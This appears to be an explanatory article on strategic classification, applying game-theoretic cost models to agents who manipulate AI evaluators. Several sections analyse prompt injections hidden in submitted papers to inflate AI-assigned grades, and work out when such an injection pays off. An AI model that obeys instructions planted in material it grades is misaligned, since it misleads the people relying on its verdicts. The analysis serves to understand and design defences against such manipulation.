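# How the cost of manipulating an AI evaluator depends on the gap between true quality and target score

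## The game between an agent and an AI evaluator

An AI evaluator is an AI system whose score or verdict decides whether an agent's work passes. The agent may be a student, a researcher, a company or another AI system. The agent wants a high score, and can get one by doing better work or by changing what the evaluator reads so that the same work scores higher. Changing what the evaluator reads takes effort and perhaps money, and the agent may get caught.

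Computer scientists study this situation as strategic classification, which means designing decision rules for agents who see the rule and can change their inputs at a cost. Economists have a parallel literature on manipulating the input to a test, which they call falsification. Models in both fields usually assume that the cost of manipulation rises with the gap between the score the work deserves and the agent's target score. This assumption predates grading by language models, and how well it fits them is an open question.

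In *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), language models graded 72 student papers and 72 research papers, first in their original form and then with added text meant to inflate the grade. The argument and evidence stayed the same. The models scored each paper from 0 to 10, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five criteria (clarity of purpose, structure, use of evidence, depth of analysis and writing quality). The average effect on the grade ranged from almost zero for one model to nearly 20 percentage points for another.

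The added text is a prompt injection, meaning text in the evaluated material that the evaluating model treats as an instruction. It can work because a language model receives its instructions and the material to be graded as one stream of text and does not reliably distinguish between them. Among milder forms of manipulation, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) lists small edits chosen to shift an AI-generated evaluation, and writing that caters to the known preferences of AI reviewers without giving them instructions.

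Authors also try this outside the laboratory. In November 2026, the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted an article containing prompts meant to get a good review from an AI reviewer, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026).

How much an author can gain by manipulating an AI evaluator depends on what the evaluator's output decides, and in several large deployments it decides little by itself. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the AAAI-26 conference in which all 22,977 papers in full review received one AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews gave no score or recommendation, and only 13.8% of the committee members who answered a survey said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. *AI could shorten CSAT's lifespan* (Jung, 2026)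 reports that more than 130 schools in South Korea are testing a tool that proposes a score for a written answer and explains it, after which the teacher accepts or revises the score. The models in the rest of this section omit this human check and treat the evaluator's verdict as final, which suits a fully automatic screen but overstates what manipulation can gain where a person checks the result.

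### Who moves first

The evaluator moves first and commits to a rule, such as "accept anything that scores 5 or more". The agent sees the rule, weighs the value of acceptance against the cost of achieving it, and decides what to submit. The evaluator then scores the submission without access to the original work. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits and the other responds. An evaluator who understands the game will judge a rule by how it performs on the submissions agents make in response, which may be quite different from the work that existed before the evaluator announced the rule.

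The standard formal version comes from Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, who call the evaluator Jury and the agent Contestant. The game has four ingredients. There is a population X of possible inputs, and a probability distribution D over it. A true classifier h gives each input x the label 1 if it deserves acceptance and −1 if it does not. A cost function c(x, y), never negative, gives the price of turning input x into input y. Play then runs as follows:

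1. Jury, who knows c, D and h, publishes a classifier f, which also labels every input 1 or −1.
2. Contestant, who knows all of this and f as well, picks a function Δ. For each true input x, Contestant submits Δ(x).

Jury's payoff is

Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))], with x drawn from D,

the probability that the verdict on the submitted input agrees with the correct verdict on the original. Contestant's payoff is

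E[f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x))], with x again drawn from D,

the average verdict minus the average cost of manipulation.

Jury is penalized only for wrong verdicts, not for manipulation itself, so a deserving Contestant who manipulates to pass a threshold that is set too high does Jury no harm. Contestant values rejection at −1 and acceptance at 1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2. If the true input already passes, Contestant leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, Contestant finds the passing input that costs least to reach and switches to it if that cost is below 2.

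Hardt and colleagues illustrate the game with school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, so an admissions office might want to use it to choose students. But books are cheap, and parents who learn of the rule can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books.

The game lets the agent see the rule because, as Hardt and colleagues argue, secrecy does not last. Information leaks, and outsiders can work out much of the rule from the decisions themselves. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. Secrecy has a further weakness when the grader is an AI, since an author who guesses which commercial model is used can test drafts on it in private.

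The assumption that Jury knows the cost function c is harder to accept. Hardt and colleagues relax many of the other assumptions in a second version of the game, where Jury still knows c but sees only a sample of labelled cases. For some kinds of cost function, they give an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal rule even in this version.

The model also assumes that Contestant calculates perfectly and manipulates if and only if the benefit exceeds the cost. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Rational Illusion* that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains and misjudge small probabilities. A rule tuned to perfect calculators may therefore reject good work while guarding against manipulation that never happens, or let through people who manipulate more than a perfect calculator would.

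### A running example

Suppose the quality of submissions is spread evenly from 0 to 10, so a tenth of them lie between 0 and 1, another tenth between 1 and 2, and so on. Work is acceptable if its quality is at least 5. Acceptance is worth 1 to the agent and rejection 0. The benefit of acceptance is 2 in the Jury and Contestant game only because the labels differ, and this difference affects nothing else. The evaluator starts with a pass mark of 5 and measures the quality of unaltered work correctly.

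The table lists the terms for an agent whose work has a quality of 4, assuming each point of added score costs 0.5.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | The score a correct judge would give the unaltered work | 4 |
| Target score | The score the agent needs to get the outcome it wants | 5 |
| Gap | Target score minus true quality | 1 |
| Benefit | What that outcome is worth to the agent | 1 |
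| Manipulation cost | Everything the agent gives up to manipulate, including effort, money, risk and penalties, in the same units as the benefit | 0.5 |
| Reach | The largest gap worth closing, where cost equals benefit | 2 |

Much of what follows depends on an agent's reach, the farthest it will move its input to be accepted. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of cost, a constant c multiplied by the distance between the true input and the submitted one. Its agents gain 2 from acceptance, so they move if c times the distance is at most 2, which gives a reach of 2/c. With a benefit of 1, the reach is 1/c, so it is 2 when c is 0.5 per point and halves if c doubles.

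True quality is the hardest item in the table to observe. An AI evaluator's score for unaltered work only estimates it, sometimes poorly. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes a test of three leading systems on more than 750 psychology essays. The AI matched the degree class awarded by human markers about half the time and often misjudged the best and worst work. Human marks are also imperfect measures of quality. In Estonia's upper secondary exam, two experts mark each essay, and a third steps in when their scores differ by more than 30%. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened with 5.5% of 7,220 essays in 2023.

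The gap equals the increase in score the agent needs only when the evaluator scores unaltered work correctly, as the running example assumes. If an evaluator would give a 4 to an honest paper that deserves a 5, an author aiming for a 5 has a gap of zero by the definition above but still misses the target. Experiments that compare an altered paper with the original measure the change from the evaluator's score for the original instead of from the paper's true quality.

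### Manipulation and improvement

In the Jury and Contestant game, the true label is that of the original input and Contestant cannot change it, so every response to the rule is a manipulation. Real agents can also respond by improving. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) uses cause and effect to distinguish gaming, which changes the prediction but not the true label, from improvement, which changes both.

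Their example is a software company that screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. An applicant who contributes more in order to get the job has improved if contributing makes people better engineers, but has gamed the screen if good engineers merely happen to contribute more. The applicant does the same thing in both cases, so the company can only tell them apart if it knows whether contributing makes people better engineers.

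A prompt injection is easy to classify by this test, because an instruction to the grader adds nothing to an essay's argument. Restyling is harder to classify, because rewriting a muddled introduction for a grader that rewards clarity probably improves the essay, while adopting a style the grader happens to like may not improve it for any other reader.

Kleinberg and Raghavan warn against treating every effort to score well as gaming. A rule that no agent could influence would prevent manipulation, but it would also give agents no reason to improve. In their classroom example, studying raises both a student's test score and homework score, while cheating on the test or looking up homework answers raises only the corresponding score. The teacher sees the two scores and chooses how much each counts. Whether any choice of weights gets the student to study depends on how effectively each kind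 of effort raises the scores. If the student can get higher scores by shifting effort from studying to cheating, no grading scheme will make studying the better choice.

*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) restates a result for a single round of evaluation: if a unit of improvement costs more than a unit of gaming, the agent never improves, whatever the rule. Over repeated rounds, an agent that looks ahead and keeps part of what it has learned can spread the cost of improving over later rounds. The effective unit cost falls from c⁺ to (1 − βγ)c⁺, where β and γ are fractions that together reflect how much the future counts and how well improvements last. For example, if improvement costs 0.8 per point and gaming costs 0.5, no rule will induce improvement in a single round. With repeated rounds and βγ = 0.5, the effective cost of improvement drops to 0.4, so a well-designed rule may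 induce it.

In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), agents close to the pass mark manipulate rather than improve, even though they have the least improving to do. Manipulation takes little effort but may fail, while improvement takes a lot of effort but is certain to work.

### Does a gap of 4 cost more than a gap of 1?

With a pass mark of 5, an agent whose work has quality 4 faces a gap of 1, and an agent whose work has quality 1 faces a gap of 4. In the books example, the larger gap costs more to close because the agent has to buy more books. An author who hides a prompt injection in a file seems to do about the same amount of work whether the paper is nearly good enough or hopeless. But the hopeless paper may be less likely to get through, or more likely to arouse suspicion if it does, and those risks are also part of the cost.

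How the cost of manipulation depends on the gap affects how reliable the evaluator's verdicts are. Suppose first a distance cost, which rises with the gap, at 0.5 per point. The agent at 4 manipulates because the cost is 0.5 and the benefit is 1. The agent at 1 would face a cost of 2, so it submits the work as it is. Manipulation is worthwhile for gaps of up to 2 points, so work of quality 3 or more passes and worse work still fails. The evaluator accepts 70% of submissions instead of the 50% that deserve it, and 80% of its verdicts are correct.

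Now suppose the cost is a flat 0.5, whatever the gap. An agent of true quality 1 then faces the same cost and the same gain as an agent of true quality 4. Every agent below the pass mark manipulates, every submission passes, and the evaluator is right half the time, as it would be if it accepted all the work unread. At a flat cost of 1.2, nobody manipulates and every verdict is correct. The switch comes at a cost of 1, where all the agents below the pass mark change their behavior at once, whatever their true quality.

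## When manipulation cost grows with the gap and when it does not

C(g) is the cost of closing a gap g. A cost of 0.5 per point and a flat cost of 0.5 are the two simplest of many possible cost functions. The most important property of any cost function is where it crosses the benefit, if it does.

Manipulation cost is usually assumed to rise with the gap. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, call a cost function valid if it is continuous, equals zero when the agent changes nothing, and increases with distance. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, assume that falsifying to a more distant score always costs strictly more. A flat cost violates both papers' assumptions because it jumps from zero to its full value at the smallest change and then stays constant.

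### The cost functions in use

*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2024) writes the cost as φ(‖x′ − x‖), where ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the true input x and the submitted input x′, and φ is any function that never decreases. The most common choice by far is plain Euclidean distance. For a single score, the distance is the gap g, and the running example uses φ(g) = 0.5g. A constant price per point suits anything the agent buys by the unit, such as books.

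In some models, manipulation cost grows with the square of the gap, so each further point takes more effort than the one before. This suits work where the easy gains come first. A writer restyling an essay for an AI grader can gain a point in minutes by fixing the opening, but gaining another may mean rewriting every paragraph.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld suggest that φ(g) = ln(1 + g) may be closer to some real costs. With this function, each further point adds less cost than the one before. That fits manipulation where an author must first learn a lot about what a grader rewards but can then manipulate further with little extra effort. Perez-Richet and Skreta draw their figures with a similar curve, g/(1 + g) times a scaling factor, which also flattens out but never rises above the scaling factor.

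The table scales each of these functions so that an agent with a benefit of 1 has a reach of 2, as in the running example. It also includes a fixed radius and a set-up cost with a slope, both explained below.

| Cost function | Formula | Cost of a gap of 1 | Reach if the benefit doubles to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.5g | 0.50 | 4 |
| Quadratic | 0.25g² | 0.25 | 2.8 |
| Logarithmic | 0.91 ln(1 + g) | 0.63 | 8 |
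| Bounded | 1.5g/(1 + g) | 0.75 | No limit |
| Fixed radius | 0 up to a gap of 2, impossible beyond | 0 | 2 |
| Flat plus slope | 0.3 + 0.35g | 0.65 | 4.9 |

With a benefit of 1, all six cost functions lead to the same verdicts: work of quality 3 or more passes and the rest fails. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld rely on this, since their method needs the largest distance worth moving but not the shape of φ. The shape matters when the stakes change. An evaluator who measures a reach of 2 in a low-stakes trial cannot tell from it how far agents will go once acceptance is worth twice as much. At that higher benefit, all work would pass under the logarithmic or the bounded cost, because with a pass mark of 5 no gap exceeds 5.

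The bounded cost also shows that a rising cost is not enough to deter manipulation across large gaps. It increases with every extra point, as is usually assumed, but never exceeds 1.5. If acceptance is worth more than 1.5, closing a gap of any size is worthwhile.

*Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) replaces the manipulation cost with a fixed radius around each agent's true input. If any input within that radius would pass, the agent moves to it, and otherwise it does nothing. The paper's examples are applicants who retake the SAT, take easier classes for a better grade average, or open and close credit cards to raise a credit score. These agents are limited by their options, such as the number of test dates, rather than by money. *Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024) points out that economists who study evidence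 have often made a similar assumption: an agent who has a document can show it for free, and one who lacks it cannot show it at any price. The paper instead allows moderate costs between these extremes, for cases such as parents who give a false address to get a child into a popular school.

**Separable.** The books example belongs to a class that Hardt and colleagues call separable, where

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

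In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function, which gives the cost of being in a given state, and the agent's cost of moving between two states is the difference between their values. This cost can be lost revenue rather than money spent. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 user tips from Apontador, a Brazilian review site, half of them spam, and treated the cost as the revenue a spammer loses by changing a message. Deleting a malware link takes no effort, but it makes the message worth much less to the spammer.

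With a single score, a separable cost only means that raising the score costs something and lowering it is free. With several scores, it means that moving between any two inputs is free in at least one direction. Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020) criticize this consequence in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*. If one student has a true average of 80 in mathematics and 95 in literature, and another has the two grades reversed, at least one of them could pass for the other at no cost, which is hard to believe. The objection applies to any AI grader that adds up marks for separate criteria, because someone who writes a clear but shallow paper cannot simply trade clarity for depth.

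In *Screening Under Fixed Cost of Misrepresentation* (Severinov and Tam, 2019), the cost of a lie does not depend on its size. A buyer knows privately how much a seller's product is worth to them, and incurs a fixed cost C for reporting any other value. Severinov and Tam give several reasons why the size of a lie might not matter. Manufacturing favourable evidence may take the same effort for a small exaggeration as for a large one, a lost reputation is lost once and for all, and people may feel that they have either been honest or not.

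In this model, small lies are never worthwhile, because a buyer who pretends to value the product slightly less gets only a slightly better deal but still incurs the full cost C. A pass mark removes this protection because the reward jumps at the threshold. An agent at 4.99 gains the whole benefit from a lie of 0.01, so at any flat cost below 1, the small lie is as attractive as a large one.

Experiments disagree on whether people mind big lies more than small ones. Severinov and Tam cite a 2018 study by Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel in which the distance between the report and the truth mattered little, and a 2013 study by Hilbig and Hessler in which people grew less willing to lie as the distortion grew. They conclude that real costs probably have a fixed part and a variable part. In the table, the fixed part is 0.3 and the variable part is 0.35 for each point. Raising the fixed part reduces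 the largest gap the agent will manipulate to close, and once it exceeds the benefit, no agent manipulates, however small the gap.

### Effort rises with the gap and then drops to zero

If manipulation costs 0.5 per point, an agent of quality 4.9 spends 0.05 to reach the pass mark of 5, an agent of quality 4 spends 0.5, and an agent of quality 3.1 spends 0.95. An agent of quality 2.9 would have to spend 1.05 to gain 1, so it spends nothing. Average spending is 0.25 for work between 4 and 5, 0.75 for work between 3 and 4, and zero for work below 3 or above 5.

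Effort rises with the gap only among the agents who manipulate. Across the whole population, it rises and then drops to zero once the gap is too large for manipulation to be worthwhile. A distance cost therefore predicts that the worst papers will contain the least manipulation, so finding that pattern would not be evidence against one. Under a flat cost of 0.5, every agent below 5 manipulates at that same cost. Telling the two apart requires looking at agents far below the pass mark, because those just below it manipulate in either case.

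A distance cost also affects the distribution of scores. Agents in the standard model either move exactly to the pass mark or don't move, since going further costs more and gains nothing. In the running example, a fifth of all submissions would score exactly 5 and none would score between 3 and 5. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that some break of this kind must appear whenever such agents respond to a rule at all, even if costs vary between agents.

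They then look for the break in three sets of real scores. Many American lenders used a credit score of 620 as the cutoff for their best loans, but the scores in a 2003 dataset show no break there. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives owners a reason to buy a few fake reviews near a rounding point, yet the ratings show no significant jump there. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did jump at the cutoffs, because teachers marking the exams raised scores that fell just short. After grading reforms in 2012 took away that opportunity, the jumps disappeared.

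The teachers knew the cutoff and could choose the exact score, while borrowers and restaurant owners have only rough control over theirs. The smooth distributions are therefore better evidence against the assumption that people can aim precisely than against the assumption that cost rises with the gap. Jagadeesan and colleagues keep the rising cost in their alternative and add random error to the pass mark each agent aims for. Authors who put a prompt injection in a paper also have, at best, rough control over their score, so a smooth spread of scores would not show that the submissions were honest.

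### Why the cost has to depend on true quality

The cost of manipulation can rise with the target score without helping an evaluator distinguish good work from bad. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), a founding paper on how employers learn about workers from costly choices such as education, explains why. Its "critical assumption" is that the signal costs less for more productive people. Otherwise everyone faces the same prices and wages and makes the same choice, so the employer learns nothing.

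Spence's example has two groups of workers. Those in the first produce 1 and pay 1 for each unit of education, while those in the second produce 2 and pay half as much per unit. Education does not affect productivity. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

- A worker in the first group ends up with 2 − y* by getting the education and 1 by skipping it, so skips it if y* is above 1.
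- A worker in the second group ends up with 2 − y*/2 or 1, so gets the education if y* is below 2.

Any requirement y* between 1 and 2 separates the groups. If both groups paid 1 per unit, no requirement would separate them, because y* would have to be above 1 to keep the first group out and below 1 to bring the second group in.

A pass mark can separate better work from worse when the cost of manipulation grows with the gap. Suppose each point of the gap costs 0.5 and agents will accept a total cost of up to 1. An agent of quality 1 can then reach a score of 3 and an agent of quality 4 can reach 6, so any pass mark between 3 and 6 accepts the better work and rejects the worse. If faking a score instead costs a tenth of that score, regardless of the agent's quality, the cost still rises with the target, from 0.5 for a score of 5 to 0.9 for a score of 9. But both agents face the same cost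 for the same score, so at any pass mark above 4, either both manipulate or neither does.

Education meets Spence's condition because each unit of it costs abler workers less. A distance cost meets the condition because a worse agent needs more points to reach the target score, so its total cost is higher. The cost per point can be the same for every agent, a property that Sundaram and colleagues call instance-invariant.

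A flat cost meets the condition only at the pass mark. Agents at or above the mark incur no cost and agents below it incur the full cost, which is why a flat cost of 1.2 gave perfect verdicts when the pass mark was 5. A flat cost cannot separate agents who are all below the mark. If the evaluator raised the pass mark to 7 while work of quality 5 remained acceptable, an agent with a good paper of quality 6 and an agent with a bad paper of quality 1 would face the same cost and make the same choice.

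A signal can stop predicting quality once everyone can produce it with little effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal with a bid. It used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job post, and click data to measure how long the worker had spent on it. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored raised the chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After language models came into wide use, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted success. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored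 ones had taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert also estimated a model of the earlier market and simulated it with the written signal removed. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The evaluators were human employers who could still compare bids and reputations, and a tailored proposal is not quite a manipulation in the sense used here. But the mechanism is Spence's, and *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* describes the same mechanism in hiring and investment, where signals are credible only to the extent that producing them takes knowledge and effort that some candidates have and others lack.

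### Increasing returns to falsification

Besides a rising cost, Perez-Richet and Skreta assume in their 2022 paper that the cost obeys an upward triangle inequality. Let c(t|s) be the cost of presenting work of true quality s as work of quality t. For any m between s and t,

c(t|m) + c(m|s) ≥ c(t|s).

One large falsification costs no more than two smaller ones that add up to it. Perez-Richet and Skreta interpret this as increasing returns to scale, meaning that the cost per point stays the same or falls as the falsification grows.

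A gap of 2 can be closed in one jump or in two steps of 1. In the table, the jump costs 1 under the linear, logarithmic and quadratic functions. The two steps together also cost 1 under the linear function, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. They cost 1.26 under the logarithmic function, which satisfies the inequality, and 0.5 under the quadratic function, which violates it. A flat cost is the extreme case of increasing returns, because every point after the first adds nothing to the cost.

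The inequality is more plausible than it may look. If the cost were quadratic and an agent could stack one manipulation on another, the agent would never make the whole jump at once. A jump that costs 1 in a single step would cost 0.5 in two equal steps, 0.25 in four, and 0.01 in a hundred. A cost that rises ever more steeply with the gap therefore protects an evaluator only if something stops agents from splitting the manipulation. Perez-Richet and Skreta allow some costs of this shape, provided that the cost of falsifying also rises fast enough with the true quality of the starting point to remove the saving from splitting.

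*Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) lists a triangle inequality and two other conditions on the manipulation cost. Adding the same amount to the true and presented attributes leaves the cost unchanged, and multiplying both by a number multiplies the cost by that number. Together, these two conditions mean that doubling the gap doubles the cost, which rules out the flat cost that the triangle inequality alone would allow.

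### A flat route puts a cap on the cost

So far each agent has had one way to manipulate. An author facing an AI grader has at least two: restyle the paper to suit the grader, which takes longer the further the paper is from passing, or insert a prompt injection, which takes about as long for any paper. Suppose the first route costs k per point and the second costs a flat F and always works. The agent takes the cheaper one and pays

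C(g) = min(kg, F).

Restyling and injection cost the same at a gap of F/k. The cost of manipulation rises as before up to that gap and stays at F beyond it. With k = 0.5 and F = 0.3, the two costs are equal at a gap of 0.6, so agents between 4.4 and 5 restyle and agents below 4.4 use the injection. Since 0.3 is less than the benefit of 1, every agent below the pass mark manipulates. The evaluator accepts all submissions instead of 70%, and the share of correct verdicts falls from 80% to 50%.

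The slope k does not affect this result. If it became ten times harder to raise the evaluator's score through style, k would rise to 5 and the cap would bind from a gap of 0.06. Almost everyone would switch from restyling to the injection, and everyone would still pass. The outcome depends on whether F is below the benefit. At F = 1.01 the flat route costs more than anyone would gain from it, so the reach is 2 and 80% of verdicts are correct, but at F = 0.99 half of them are wrong. A designer who measured the cost of manipulation only on papers that narrowly failed would see it rise with the gap, as the theory assumes, and would miss the cap.

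Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that when falsification costs nothing, no test can give the receiver any information, and the best policy is to approve everyone or reject everyone, depending on the average quality. With a single pass mark, a flat cost of 0.3 leads to the same verdicts as a cost of zero.

Hardt and colleagues extend their algorithm to agents who can choose among several routes, so that the cost of manipulation is the minimum of several separable costs, though the running time grows exponentially with the number of separable costs. They also show that any cost function on a finite set of inputs can be written as such a minimum, given enough separable costs. But the algorithm only looks for the best rule available under the given cost, and there may be no good rule if one route has a low cost that does not grow with the gap.

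The cost of the second route rises with the gap if worse papers are more likely to be caught. If each point of gap adds 10 percentage points to the chance of getting caught, and getting caught costs 2, the second route costs 0.3 + 0.2g. It becomes the less costly route at a gap of 1, and its cost equals the benefit at a gap of 3.5. Papers of quality 1.5 or more therefore get through, and 65% of verdicts are correct. That is worse than the 80% without the injection, but the modest slope keeps the evaluator from accepting every paper.

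Perez-Richet and Skreta's main example is similar: car makers used software that lowered a vehicle's emissions during official tests. Writing such software presumably costs about the same for a slightly dirty engine as for a very dirty one, so if the total cost rises with the gap, most of the rise must come from fines and the risk of discovery.

### When the flat route sometimes fails

An injection may also do nothing. Let r be the probability that the flat route works, and suppose that the agent pays F either way and gets one attempt. The expected gain is r times the benefit, so for an agent with no better option the route is worth taking when

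r × benefit > F.

With a benefit of 1 and F = 0.3, the injection has to succeed more than 30% of the time to be worthwhile. The required success rate falls as F falls, so at F = 0.01, a rate of 2% is enough.

Agents near the pass mark can restyle instead of using the injection, and restyling is certain to get them through. An agent with a gap of g nets 1 − 0.5g by restyling and an average of r − 0.3 by using the injection. The table shows which agents choose the injection and how this affects the verdicts.

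| Probability r | Who uses the flat route | Submissions accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or less | Nobody | 70% | 80% |
| 0.5 | Quality below 3.4 | 83% | 67% |
| 0.8 | Quality below 4 | 92% | 58% |
| 1 | Quality below 4.4 | 100% | 50% |

An unreliable injection therefore attracts agents with the worst papers, who have nothing else to try. This reverses the effort curve, because agents just below the target score put effort into a method that is certain to work, while those far below it rely on one that may fail.

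Limiting agents to a single attempt matters a great deal. If they can resubmit and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, an agent who finds one attempt worthwhile will also find the next one worthwhile, and will keep trying until it passes. Every agent below the pass mark then eventually passes, at an expected cost of F/r, or 0.6 when r is 0.5. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because an injection that fails once may well fail again on the same grader.

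The probability r may also fall as the gap grows. If r were 1 − 0.2g, the injection would be worth trying only up to a gap of 3.5, even though its cost stayed the same. An injection that adds at most 2 points cannot close a larger gap, so it amounts to manipulation within a fixed radius. In the running example, it would lower the cost of passing but would not change any verdict, since agents could already close a gap of 2 by restyling.

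An average effect cannot distinguish these cases. The largest average effect in Wanjura and colleagues' experiment was nearly 2 points out of 10. If every paper gained 2 points, no author could close a gap of more than 2. If half the papers gained 4 points and the rest gained nothing, an author with a gap of 4 would have an even chance of passing, which is well worth taking at F = 0.3.

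## Where to set a pass mark when the cost is known

An evaluator who knows how far agents will inflate their scores to pass can raise the pass mark by that amount. In the running example, the cost of 0.5 per point gives agents a reach of 2, so a pass mark of 5 lets in work of quality as low as 3. If the evaluator raises the mark to 7, an agent of quality 5 can still reach it at a cost of 1, which equals the benefit of passing. An agent of quality 4.9 would face a cost of 1.05 and gives up, so the evaluator now accepts all work that meets the intended standard of 5 and nothing below it.

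As before, a fifth of agents manipulate the evaluator, at an average cost of 0.5 each. But they are now the agents with true quality between 5 and 7, whose work is good enough, rather than the inadequate ones between 3 and 5.

### Why one threshold is enough

Hardt and colleagues prove that when the cost is separable, Jury can do no better than a threshold of this kind, even though it could accept any set of inputs. A cost is separable if it equals a number c₂(y) for the submitted input minus a number c₁(x) for the true one, or zero if that difference is negative.

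1. Take any rule f, and let m be the lowest value of c₂ among the inputs that f accepts. This is the cheapest way to pass. A Contestant with true input x can pass for max{0, m − c₁(x)} and will do so if that is less than 2. The rule therefore ends up accepting exactly the Contestants with c₁(x) > m − 2.
2. Two rules with the same m accept the same people, whatever else they accept or reject. So Jury can replace f with the rule "accept every input whose c₂ is at least m" and get the same verdicts.
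3. Jury now has only one number to choose. A threshold of s on the c₂ scale lets in the Contestants with c₁(x) > s − 2. To let in those with c₁ above t, Jury sets s = t + 2.

The threshold goes up by 2 because acceptance is worth 2 in Hardt and colleagues' payoffs. In the running example acceptance is worth 1, so the threshold goes up by 1 on the cost scale. Work of quality 5 is at 2.5 on that scale, and adding 1 gives 3.5, which corresponds to a score of 7.

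When the evaluator looks at several attributes and the cost is linear, each attribute has a price per unit, and the best rule adds up the attributes using those prices as weights. The labelled data determine only the pass mark. An attribute that costs little to fake gets little weight, however well it predicts quality in unaltered work, and an expensive attribute gets a large weight even if it predicts nothing. This happens because the model lets Contestant trade one attribute for another at no cost as long as the total price stays the same, so only the total remains informative after manipulation. Sundaram and colleagues found it hard to believe that students' grades could be traded this way.

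Of the cost functions tabulated earlier, only the linear one has the separable form, since 0.25g² can't be written as a function of the target minus a function of the starting point. For a single score, a simpler argument covers the others. Suppose that lowering a score costs nothing and that a larger increase never costs less than a smaller one. Agents below the lowest accepted score will aim for that score, and any rejected agents above it can lower their score to it at no cost. Every accept-or-reject rule therefore accepts the same agents as a pass mark at its lowest accepted score. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) makes much the same argument for inputs with many features, ranking them by the probability that they deserve acceptance.

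### Choosing the threshold from labelled data

When Jury has only a sample of correctly labelled cases, Hardt and colleagues' Algorithm 1 turns the sample and the cost function into a threshold:

1. For each example, compute c₁ and add 2. This is the threshold that a Contestant with that input could only just reach. If the scale does not go that high, use the highest value within reach.
2. Add one more candidate, an infinite threshold, which rejects everyone.
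3. For each candidate, count the examples whose label disagrees with the verdict they would get after manipulation.
4. Publish the candidate with the fewest disagreements.

There is no need to try other thresholds, because the count changes only when the threshold passes one of the examples.

Suppose a teacher has correctly marked six papers at 2, 4, 4.8, 5.2, 6 and 9, and the last three are acceptable. With a reach of 2, the candidate pass marks are 4, 6, 6.8, 7.2, 8 and 10. The last would be 11, but the scale stops at 10. A pass mark of 6.8 wrongly passes the paper at 4.8, and a pass mark of 8 wrongly fails the paper at 5.2. The algorithm returns 7.2 because it produces no errors. The ideal pass mark is 7, and more papers close to the borderline would bring the result closer to it.

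Hardt and colleagues prove that with m examples the result is within ε of the best achievable accuracy, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

2√(ln(m + 1)/m) + √(ln(2/δ)/(8m)) ≤ ε/8.

This is a loose worst-case guarantee. The formula requires about 400,000 examples for 95% confidence of coming within 10 percentage points of the best accuracy.

The algorithm runs quickly even when the true classifier is too complicated for any efficient algorithm to learn, because manipulation removes every distinction except position on the cost scale. Losing those distinctions also limits the best achievable accuracy. If good and bad work are thoroughly mixed along the cost scale, the best threshold may do little better than guessing.

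In many standard models the limit has no effect. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) restates a known result for the usual setting, in which the cost depends on distance and everyone knows the cost. In that setting, the best achievable accuracy is the same whether or not agents manipulate. In the running example, a pass mark of 7 makes every verdict correct, as a mark of 5 would if no one manipulated.

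### The spam experiment

For their test on the Apontador tips, Hardt and colleagues kept the 15 most informative of 60 features and rescaled each to a standard deviation of 1. They then used their judgment to set the costs of changing these features. Removing a web address, email address or phone number costs a spammer 1 per standard deviation, as does gaining followers. Changing the number of words or capital letters costs 0.1.

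They compared the result with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignores manipulation. To keep the comparison fair, they deliberately gave their own algorithm wrong assumptions. It assumed a purely linear cost with somewhat inaccurate prices, while the simulated spammers faced a partly quadratic cost, with a quadratic share of 0.1 or 0.3. The algorithm still beat the standard classifier once spammers manipulated even a little. A hybrid that treated the standard classifier's score as one more attribute that is costly to change did better over a wide range of conditions.

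Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) repeated the experiment in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* and added their own method, which predicts how users will respond to each candidate rule and trains on the altered inputs. This method can therefore use the true mixed cost.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard classifier, no manipulation | 81% |
| Standard classifier, with manipulation | about 54% |
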